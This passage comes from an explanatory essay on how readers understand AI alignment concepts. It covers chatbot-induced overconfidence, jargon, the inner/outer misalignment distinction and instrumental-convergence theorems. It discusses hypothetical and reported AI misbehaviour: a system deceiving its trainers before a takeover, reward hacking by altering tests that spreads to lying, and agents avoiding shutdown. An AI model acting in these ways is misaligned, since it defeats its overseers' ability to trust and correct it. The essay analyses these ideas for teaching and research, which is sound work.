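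Both groups read the same words, so the quality of the text cannot account for the difference. But a larger fall can come from a higher first rating or a lower second one. Suppose both groups started with an average of 5, and the chatbot group then wrote explanations worth 3.5 while the other group wrote explanations worth 4. The extra half-point would reflect worse writing, not extra confidence at the start. The chatbot group would still have failed to see how little they had taken in, which is a form of the illusion. But the remedy would be different, because the problem would be inattentive reading rather than an inflated sense of what they had learned.

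The experiment also cannot show which aspect of using the chatbot made the difference. Chatbot users typed the questions, knew that the answers came from ChatGPT and read them in a chat window, and any of these could have mattered. They may have mistaken knowledge they could get by asking for knowledge they already had, as people do with the internet. The result needs a larger replication by other researchers, because the experiment had only 102 students in three groups and the comparison with people who read the same texts had a p-value of 0.030.

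PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a related experiment. People who answered questions with the help of AI were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, and most pasted the question into the chat and accepted its answer. This is not a replication, because a person can accept a correct answer without claiming to be able to explain it. Both findings still suggest that people who use a chatbot can't easily tell from their own confidence when they are wrong.

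The finding may also apply to chatbots that explain alignment, such as the one on AISafety.info, though no one has tested this. If it does, readers who ask the chatbot about inner misalignment may learn less than people who read the same summary on an ordinary page, and may be worse at predicting how well they could explain the idea.

### A few coined terms in plain prose

Most alignment explainers use a handful of coined terms, such as "mesa-optimiser" or "instrumental convergence", which readers will need if they read further on the subject. Although these terms make the prose less fluent, they sometimes raise readers' confidence.

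*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One example was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing the sweet can result in visible light, which anyone who had read the question already knew. A second version added a remark about colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy, and that the absorbed energy can come out again as visible light.

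Jargon made the circular explanations more satisfying. Ratings rose by 0.68 points when the researchers added jargon to the plain words and by 0.40 when they replaced the plain words with it. Jargon did not make the complete explanations more satisfying, and replacing their plain words with it lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. It did not make any of the explanations easier to understand, and in most cases it made them harder.

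Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon must fill it. Participants did rate circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this difference accounted statistically for much of the added satisfaction. The effect remained when invented words replaced real ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", so participants could not have been relying on what they knew about the terms.

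The jargon also changed how people judged their own explanations. In one experiment, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, then predicted how good another person would think their own explanations of the same phenomena were. They made higher predictions for the phenomena they had seen explained with jargon. After they wrote their explanations, their ratings fell by 0.42 of a point for these phenomena and rose by 0.17 for the others.

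The researchers asked 421 other people to rate the explanations, to check whether the predictions had been too high. People had underestimated how well they would do whether or not they had read jargon, although the researchers had expected those who read it to overestimate. About 78% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained none of it. For these explanations, the predictions people made after writing, but not before, were reliably related to the ratings they received.

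On this evidence, jargon made people worse at judging which things they could explain well, but it did not make them overconfident overall. The analysis was exploratory, and the raters were laypeople who gave higher marks to explanations that kept the jargon, so their ratings did not measure accuracy.

Circular explanations are easy to write in alignment because many of the terms name an outcome. Suppose an author says that the robot vacuum cleaner followed the walls of the workshop because it was inner misaligned. Replacing the term with its definition gives "the vacuum cleaner had the wrong goal because it had the wrong goal". An informative explanation would mention the dust along the walls of the flats where it trained. Readers can catch the circularity by making this substitution. If they don't, the term may satisfy them the way "heat conduction" satisfied Yudkowsky's student.

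Alignment terms differ from those in the experiments in ways that could matter. Explainers usually define their terms, which should help readers notice when a term adds nothing. But "inner misalignment" consists of ordinary words, so readers may not recognize it as a technical term and may think they know what it means from the words alone.

Jargon can also be useful. In several of their experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo found that it made people more inclined to defer to experts. An unfamiliar term might therefore remind a newcomer that there is more to learn, even while it makes a poor explanation more satisfying.

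### When a rise in confidence is an illusion

Simplification also helps people understand. Salzmann and colleagues cite a comparison in which video abstracts and plain-language summaries improved comprehension more than published abstracts, for people with and without careers in science. They also cite research in which AI-generated summaries improved comprehension while adding to the easiness effect. Readers of a plain text may feel more confident than readers of a technical one because they have learned more.

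Suppose readers of a technical text expect to answer 40% of test questions correctly and get 35% right, while readers of a plain version expect 65% and get 60%. The plain version raises both confidence and performance by 25 points, and both groups overestimate themselves by 5 points. If readers of the plain version had scored only 45%, they would have overestimated themselves by 20 points, and the plain version would have increased the illusion of understanding. Researchers who measure only confidence cannot distinguish these two cases.

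When researchers have measured performance, ease has not always led to overconfidence. In *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel had 133 students either watch an explainer video or read its script before reading a longer text. As the researchers expected, the video made the content seem easier and more interesting. They had also thought it might lead students to overestimate themselves, but the students underestimated themselves instead. Two earlier comparisons of video and text that Krebs and colleagues review found no significant difference in how people judged their own performance. These studies give little support to the idea that video causes more overconfidence than text.

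The test must also measure the ability that people feel confident about. The students in the experiment by Salzmann and colleagues became more confident that they could evaluate a study, but a quiz about its contents would not show whether they could. A student might repeat every finding without knowing whether the sample was large enough or the statistics supported the conclusion. Scharrer and colleagues similarly point out that non-experts can understand information without having the background knowledge to judge whether it is valid.

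A reader whose comprehension has improved can still have an illusion of understanding. Viewers of a good film about instrumental convergence may be able to repeat the argument accurately, and they would be right to feel sure that they had followed it. If they also feel able to judge whether it is sound, they would need a different test of that ability, such as finding an assumption that the conclusion depends on and explaining what would happen if it were false.

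## Applying a term to a new case: inner misalignment

A reader who has finished a good explainer should be able to define inner misalignment. Using the term is harder, because the reader has to decide whether it fits a description of a system that behaves badly. Explainers often rely on two video-game examples in which the decision is easy. When an alignment researcher tried a slightly harder pair of examples on people who worked on alignment full-time, many gave answers that contradicted each other.

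### The definition from 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" for a narrower problem than the one many explainers describe. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs and chose one that worked, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition concerns the system's internal structure, behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is an optimiser.

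The training procedure is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well on its criterion, the base objective. The network it produces may or may not be another optimiser. A network that labels photographs generally does no searching of its own, but training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and selects the plan with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and call its criterion for selecting plans the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training, not one that a programmer wrote.

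In the 2019 sense, solving inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and solving outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers intend. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it cannot be inner misaligned, however badly it behaves. Developers might avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimisers from arising.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent therefore earns the same reward in training whether it pursues "reach a door" or "reach something red". If a new maze has blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects. To apply the 2019 term to an agent that goes to the red objects, a reader would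 also need to know that it was searching for routes to them rather than just turning towards red out of habit.

### What the short version leaves out

Explainers shorten these definitions. A Stanford lecture defines outer alignment as whether the objective captures what we actually want. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, which Adam Jones wrote for the organisation's alignment course in 2024, uses three symbols. X is what the human wants, X′ is the proxy goal the human gives the AI, and X″ is the goal that the AI's actions imply. Outer misalignment means X′ differs from X, and inner misalignment means X″ differs from X′.

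According to a footnote in the article, the terms come from the 2019 paper and may not suit systems very unlike the ones considered there. But in the main text, the goal a system "tries to pursue" means whatever the system appears to be optimising. Hubinger and colleagues used a separate term for that, the behavioural objective, and pointed out that arguably even a brick has one, since it behaves perfectly like a brick. The short version leaves out the condition that the trained system is itself an optimiser.

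The robot vacuum cleaner that learned to follow walls shows why the condition could matter. It might use a map of the room to search for routes that keep it beside a wall, or it might have only a reflex that steers it left when the wall on its left gets further away. Both machines ignore the sawdust in the middle of the workshop, so both are inner misaligned in the short sense, but only the planner is in the 2019 sense. If someone pushed a workbench against the wall, the planner could find a way round it and keep following the wall, while the other machine might end up circling the workbench. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that keep finding ways to pursue the wrong objective when conditions change.

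Shah, Varma and colleagues deliberately dropped the condition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor any desire to pursue it. A system trained with correct feedback shows goal misgeneralisation if, in a new setting, it still has the abilities needed for the intended task but behaves in a way that fits another goal. In one of their examples, a language model was given ten worked dialogues about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before answering. When then given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" This fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and it meets their definition whether or not the model was searching for anything.

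In other cases the meaning seems to have drifted. In a comment on Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), one of the 2019 researchers wrote that the original definitions were precise but covered only optimisers, and that people, including the commenter, had since begun using the terms more widely. In November 2020, seventeen months after the paper, Hubinger reported in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* that there was a lot of confusion about how to define the two terms.

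*Levels of goals and alignment* describes the confusion from a learner's side. When someone gave an example of inner misalignment, its author would wonder how they had established that a mesa-optimiser was present, a question that a learner who had read only the short version would not have known to ask. The author found out much later that the two of them had been talking about different things.

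### Two games with clear answers

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to maximise the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

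This is outer misalignment, because the points were a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted. They had assumed a high score would mean a finished race. The agent's behaviour matched the reward very well in the same game it had trained on. DeepMind (2020) used the boat in its own explainer to show how extra rewards along the way to a goal can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The standard example of inner misalignment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and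 ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level.

CoinRun results are harder to interpret than a short retelling suggests, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A reader who knew only the 59% figure could easily draw the wrong conclusion that the agent was aiming for the coin.

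Langosco and colleagues also needed further experiments to identify the agent's goal, because its behaviour fit both "move right" and "move towards a tall wall that faces left". The experiments favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the system that chooses actions had learned a direction as its stand-in for the coin, while the part that estimates future reward had learned a location.

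The experiments don't show that the agent is an optimiser in the 2019 sense. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a level. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other it is a "device" that follows a policy nobody optimised for a reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average over its paths,

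*p*(τ if it is pursuing a reward) > *p*(τ if it is a device).

A system could pass this behavioural test without searching through plans. So the textbook case of inner misalignment clearly fits the explainers' definition, but nobody can tell from the agent's behaviour whether it fits the original definition.

Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), gives a rule that classifies both games correctly. When a competent system does something undesirable, we score its behavior with the original reward function. A high score indicates outer misalignment and a low score indicates inner misalignment. The boat scores well by circling, and the agent that runs past the coin scores nothing. The rule works here because each game has a programmed score that anyone can compute for any situation. Ngo warns that the rule becomes unclear when the new situation is very different from training, because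 there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

### The pull-request quiz

In January 2023, an alignment researcher published a quiz about such a situation. A company trains an AI system to write pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Programmers tell the system in conversation what they want and check whether each pull request is useful. If it is, they merge it into the program and the system gets a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add only useless print statements.

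The quiz then gives a more detailed scenario. The training is the same and the programmers still judge correctly, but the system realizes during training that it is being trained. It writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

The reader has to classify the failure in each scenario as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. Some months earlier, the researcher had given the quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the short scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the detailed one inner misalignment.

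These verdicts conflict because the detailed scenario is one way the short one could have happened. The short version doesn't rule out that the system was tricking the programmers all along, so anyone who is sure that the detailed scenario is inner misalignment should call the short one either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

The researcher suggested several explanations. People may have judged by what the description discussed, calling a failure outer if it discussed only training and inner if it mentioned the system's thinking. This predicts both answers, but the label would then depend on the description rather than the failure, since most failures involve both a training process that produced the system and some thinking by the system that led to the harm. People may instead have treated deception as the sign of inner misalignment. That would explain their answer to the detailed scenario,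 but the short one should then have seemed ambiguous, because it doesn't say whether there was any deception.

Two other explanations reflect better on the people who took the quiz. They may have assumed, as people normally do when told a story, that the short scenario included every relevant detail, and concluded that there was no trick because none was mentioned. Or they may have thought a trick was unlikely and rounded "probably outer" up to "outer". Someone told that an animal is a bird may say that it can fly, then take this back on learning that it is a penguin, without being confused about birds. The researcher found the first explanation plausible but would have bet against it, and doubted the second. But a commenter replied that the second was more or less how he had reasoned. He thought the short scenario was ambiguous but much more likely to be outer misalignment.

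The quiz format may have contributed too. Another commenter pointed out that people who have just answered "outer" may expect the next answer to be "inner". Those who knew the 2019 paper had a further reason to answer "inner", because Hubinger and colleagues had treated deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training as a means to some other end, as part of the inner problem. Giving each scenario to a different group and asking for a probability instead of a label would help to separate these explanations.

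The researcher also cautioned that people changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed the scenarios, so the quiz is much weaker evidence of what alignment researchers believe when they have time to think. The published account gives no exact counts, and the group was too small for a precise estimate anyway.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

Each of three definitions gives a consistent pair of answers, but only after the reader makes a choice that the scenarios leave open.

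An objective-based definition compares what the designers want, the objective they use in training and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Outer misalignment is a gap between the first two, and inner misalignment is a gap between the last two. BlueDot's three letters follow this pattern. To apply the definition, the reader has to say what the training objective was, and two possible objectives gave the same reward every time during training. If the objective was how useful a programmer judges a change to be, the farms fail by that standard and the misalignment is inner. If it was whether a person merges the change, the farms do very well and the misalignment is outer.

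Developers could sometimes settle the matter by asking the programmers how they would have rated the farms, or by using a model of their judgments to predict the ratings. But as a commenter on the quiz objected, a reward nobody gave during training cannot have influenced the finished system, so it is a strange basis for deciding what went wrong.

Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, traces some of the difficulty with the terms to a change in the systems they describe. People first used them for artificial general intelligence, where outer alignment meant writing down all human values, and later for systems with narrow jobs. An objective that is supposed to include all human values is plainly defective if it permits human farms, but a company that wants a tool for writing code may feel that it shouldn't have to mention them.

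A generalisation-based definition considers only the feedback that developers actually gave, not hypothetical rewards. Misalignment is outer if the developers gave bad feedback during training, and inner if they gave good feedback but the system behaved badly in a new situation. The programmers in both scenarios approved only useful pull requests, which suggests that the misalignment is inner in both. But if good feedback rewards useful work only when the system did it for the right reasons, the programmers in the detailed scenario gave bad feedback whenever they rewarded the trick. The misalignment in that scenario is then outer, and the short scenario doesn't contain enough information to decide.

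Ngo proposes classifying a failure by its main cause. It is outer misalignment if the main cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner misalignment if it was inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a training method to settle on one policy over another that would have scored equally well. One way to tell is to estimate how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The quiz doesn't include this information. The classification could also change as technology improves, because developers who learned to penalise patterns of activity inside a network could prevent more failures by changing the rewards. More failures would then count as outer misalignment, which Ngo considers a good feature of the definition.

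| Definition | What the reader has to assume | Short scenario | Detailed scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | The objective was how useful programmers judge a change to be | Inner | Inner |
| Objective-based | The objective was whether a person merges a change | Outer | Outer |
| Generalisation-based | Good feedback rewards useful changes | Inner | Inner |
| Generalisation-based | Good feedback rewards useful changes made for the right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
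| Cause-based | A few corrected rewards would have prevented the farms | Outer | Outer |
| Cause-based | Corrected rewards would have made little difference | Inner | Inner |

No row has "outer" for the short scenario and "inner" for the detailed one, which were the most common answers. Readers also cannot use BlueDot's formula, which compares X″ with X′, unless they know what X′ is.

### A finding from 2025

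A test of transfer should use a case that the reader's explainer did not discuss. MIT's *Week 3: Inner Alignment*, a course reading list, includes two candidates from 2025. Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning a language model (training it further, usually on a smaller set of examples) on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. The AI company Anthropic reports that misalignment can emerge from reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how developers compute it, as the boat did. A student might file both under inner misalignment because of the week's title.

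A simplified case shows why this would be hasty. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it when its programs pass automatic tests. The model learns to pass by altering the tests. Later it also lies to users about medicine, although nobody rewarded it for lying.

Altering the tests is like circling in the lagoon, because both earned reward. The lies are harder to classify. Under an objective-based definition, the reader has to ask how the training objective would have scored a lie about medicine, but the tests score only programs. The company might say its real objective was "be a helpful programmer", but it would then be filling in the missing part of the objective after the fact.

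Under the generalisation-based definition, the misalignment is outer because some of the feedback was bad. But the bad feedback concerned only code, and the harm to users came from how the model generalised from it. If the company had rewarded one altered test among a million honestly written programs, blaming the feedback for everything that followed would seem odd. The definition doesn't specify how much of the feedback must be bad for a failure to count as outer rather than inner.

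Asking about causes is more useful here because it suggests an experiment. The company could retrain the model with tests that the model cannot alter. If the lies remain, the company has to look for another cause. If they disappear, faulty rewards were a large part of the cause, and the misalignment was mainly outer on Ngo's definition. That result still wouldn't explain why a habit learned on code had spread to medicine, which is a question about inductive bias.

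Under any definition of inner misalignment that mentions what the designers want, two identical models with identical training can get different labels. Suppose researchers deliberately fine-tune a model to give one narrow kind of bad answer to see what else changes. If the model starts to behave badly elsewhere, the misalignment looks inner, because the training examples match the researchers' intentions. Now suppose a company puts the same examples into its training data by mistake and ends up with an identical model. The misalignment then looks outer, because the training data is not what the designers wanted.

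### Whether to repair the pair or drop it

Wentworth argued in 2020 that researchers were putting many failures on the wrong side. He took outer alignment to mean that good performance in training is a reliable guide to good performance in use. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the training situations:

π* = argmax E[Σ *r*ₜ].

If a harmful policy is the best one by this standard, then the objective and the training environment together allowed it, and outer alignment has failed. If a better policy exists, training failed to find it. So if outer alignment holds, inner misalignment can arise only because training's search for a policy was imperfect.

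Wentworth's definition would make CoinRun, the standard example of inner misalignment, an outer failure, because an agent that runs right does as well in the training levels as one that pursues the coin. His own examples treat evolution as a training process that selects for reproduction. He classes birth control as an outer failure because it did not exist in the environment that shaped people, and masturbation as an inner failure because it did exist there and a perfect search would probably have eliminated it.

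A commenter objected that no training environment is exactly like the world, so almost every failure after deployment would count as outer misalignment. Wentworth answered that developers can still aim for systems that cope with the differences. After more discussion, he decided the disagreement was largely about words. Unlike him, the others counted errors of generalisation as inner misalignment even without an inner optimiser. He accepted that their definitions were reasonable but thought the names were misleading, and said they had misled him.

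In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner objects to the plan of finding an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment) and training a system to care only about that objective (inner alignment). Turner argues that this would be a mistake even if it worked. For example, developers who want diamonds might train a system to maximise a clever person's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. A system that cares only about the estimate has a reason to look for plans that fool the person. Turner prefers to think of reward as a chisel, a tool that shapes what the system cares about but doesn't have to resemble it.

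A mismatch between the training objective and the learned goal is not always bad. Suppose a company rewards a vacuum cleaner for each gram of dust it collects, but the machine learns to pursue clean floors instead. By BlueDot's formula, it is inner misaligned because its learned goal differs from the training objective. But a machine that did pursue grams might empty its bag onto the carpet and collect the dust again, so the owner is better off with the mismatch. Ngo's definition excludes this case because it counts a failure as inner misalignment only if the behaviour is undesirable. Explainers can easily lose that condition when they shorten the definition.

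Turner objects to some uses of the terms more than others. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said that one generally cannot divide a system into outer and inner alignment parts, but who uses the words for a particular two-step strategy. The researcher behind the pull-request quiz similarly concluded that CoastRunners and CoinRun have clear labels but many failures do not, and that the terms are more useful for organising a plan than for diagnosing what went wrong. Even for plans, the researcher would rather talk directly about the quality of feedback and the range of training data.

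Others defend the distinction between inner and outer misalignment as an excellent starting point, at least for systems whose reward depends only on their visible behaviour. For these systems, misalignment is outer if the system did the wrong thing in training and was rewarded for it, and inner otherwise. Both farm scenarios then count as inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded a useless pull request. Defenders accept that the distinction can break down if the reward also depends on the system's thoughts. Their rule makes one of the choices in the table explicit, and critics could agree with how it classifies the farms while still doubting that the label is very useful.

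Replacing "inner misalignment" with "goal misgeneralisation" does not settle the matter either. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo argues that the newer term left some alignment researchers more confused, because it suggests that the system missed a correct way to generalise, when the real trouble is that "correct generalisation" is not well defined. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, and nothing in training had distinguished the two. Langosco and colleagues therefore call it goal misgeneralisation only *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. This dependence on the designers' intent is easy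 to overlook in CoinRun, because everyone knows that the aim is to get the coin.

BlueDot's article teaches the pair together with some of the criticisms: that failures can be ambiguous or have both causes, that reward may have less to do with what a system learns than the framework implies, and that future systems may have no specified reward function. BlueDot still considers the terms worth knowing because people in the field use them so widely. This is sensible, since a student who avoided the terms could not read much of the literature. But the criticisms come after a series of labelled examples, so the student learns that some cases are hard to classify but doesn't have to classify one.

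One of those examples may be hard to classify. The human wants a valuable company, and the proxy goal is a rising share price. In training, the AI is rewarded when positive news articles appear about the share price, and after deployment it hires journalists to write them. BlueDot calls this inner misalignment because the AI has not pursued the share price. But the AI was rewarded for articles, and it produced them. If the feedback was the real training objective, the fault lies in the feedback, as it did in CoastRunners, and the misalignment is outer. A student who applied the definition carefully enough to notice this might reasonably conclude that they had misunderstood it.

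### Marking a reader's answer

The alignment researchers corrected themselves quickly once someone questioned their answers, so most of them probably already knew what inner misalignment is but had not used that knowledge. The quiz suggests that people can work with a term every day and still apply it by a cue, such as a mention of what the system is thinking, without noticing that they aren't using the definition. Newcomers have less knowledge to draw on when someone questions them, but the quiz did not test any newcomers.

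The experts also have trouble because the right label depends on which definition they use and on an objective that the short scenario leaves out, and more study would not change that. In the experiment on physics videos, any physicist could mark a student wrong for saying that force runs out, but nobody can mark "outer" wrong for the short scenario without first settling both the definition and the objective. A test that scored readers against one official label would partly measure whether they had read the same explainer as the person who wrote the test.

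A fair test could use cases like CoinRun, where the reward is explicit and the main definitions agree, to see whether readers can apply the term. For cases like the farms, the marker could ask for a reason and give credit for identifying what the answer depends on. A reader who says "it depends on whether the objective was useful code or merged code" has understood the term better than one who confidently picks the label the marker had in mind. The marker could also check for consistency, which doesn't require an official answer. Someone who calls the detailed scenario inner misalignment and is certain that the short one is outer has made an error under any of these definitions.

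## Telling an argument from an established result: instrumental convergence

A reader may use a term correctly and still be wrong about how well established the claim it refers to is. Readers can easily make this mistake about instrumental convergence, because the term covers an informal argument, several mathematical theorems, philosophers' assessments of both, and experiments in which language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Someone who follows the argument in a film and later hears that researchers have proved a theorem about it may conclude that they proved the argument itself.

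### The informal thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged, unless designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He claimed that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and would calculate no more if someone switched it off.

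Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together they suggest that we can predict something about a very intelligent machine without knowing its final goal. He supported both with reasoning and examples rather than data, and presented many of his claims as speculative.

The weakest step in the thesis is the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on its costs, risks and alternatives, as well as its usefulness.

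Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents will pursue power. The third, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs, is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over everyone else. An explainer that makes a convincing case for the first claim has not given readers a reason to believe the third.

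### Three chances in four

A small example shows what the theorems add. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and go to one of three other end states, A, B or C. All four states take equally long to reach, and the agent remains in whichever it picks, so its best choice depends only on their rewards.

If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, there is no chance of a tie, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With *n* other end states instead of three, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99.

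This agent, which has no fear of being switched off, usually stays on because the highest reward could be in any of four places, and it can reach three of them only by staying on.

Being able to choose later matters as much as surviving. Suppose staying on sent the agent to A, B or C at random, with equal chances. It would then compare the average of three unknown rewards with the unknown reward for shutdown. If the reward distribution is symmetric around its mean, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on, even though it survives in three of the four end states.

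### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved much more general results of this kind. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible reward functions:

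POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V**(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one neighboring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

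Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most of the ways a given set of rewards can be arranged among the states. In the end-state example, the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 have 24 possible arrangements, and the 10 falls on shutdown in six of them. Staying on is optimal in the other 18, and the same is true for any four different numbers. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. They also proved that an agent maximising its average reward over an unlimited future tends to avoid shutdown if it could instead settle in any of several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, escaping from a nearby ghost is optimal for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

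Mathematically, these results are as secure as any theorem with a checked proof. But they apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the symmetries are hard to satisfy. They explicitly conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone else.

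They also warn that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A reader who remembers only that "most reward functions" favour avoiding shutdown has forgotten that warning.

### When training chooses the goal

Suppose a company trains the agent in the end-state example to accept shutdown, and 90% of the goals this training is likely to produce make shutdown the best outcome. The remaining 10% are spread evenly over the arrangements that favour A, B or C.

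| Best end state | Arrangements of the rewards | Probability with random rewards | Probability after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 of 24 | 25% | 90% |
| A, B or C | 18 of 24 | 75% | 10% |

The arrangement is now 90% likely to favour shutdown, even though 18 of the 24 possible arrangements still favour staying on. Each of the six that favour shutdown has a probability of 15%, while each of the other 18 has about 0.6%. The theorem is about the number of arrangements, and their probabilities depend on the company's training.

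Training could also make matters worse by rewarding only finished work. If an agent can finish nothing after a shutdown, the chance that staying on is best for it might then rise from 75% to 99%. Even a reader who knows the theorem perfectly would have to study the training to tell which case applies.

The example also treats the reward as the agent's goal, which would be wrong for a system that is inner misaligned.

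Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, remove the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a decision based on an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. Suppose that Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. He prefers to die, but swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes him prefer a piece of fruit. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable if every setting that leads to death can be rearranged into *n* variants that lead to survival, and no two of these settings share a variant. Then, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many lead to survival as to death.

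The agent need not be clever. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. It survives under five of the six settings without any goal or planning, but whoever operates it can set the number to 1 every time. So the later theorem covers many more kinds of agent, but it doesn't establish which settings people will use. Turner and Tadepalli say they are speculating when they suggest that retargetable training may eventually produce agents that take power from humanity.

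They also caution in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes what a trained agent wants. The caution fits Turner's comparison of reward to a chisel. In later forum comments, he stood by the retargetability paper but said he fantasised about retracting the one on optimal policies. He also complained that a conference talk had cited his retargetability results as showing that most reward functions encourage power-seeking, though the results had not shown this for real trained systems.

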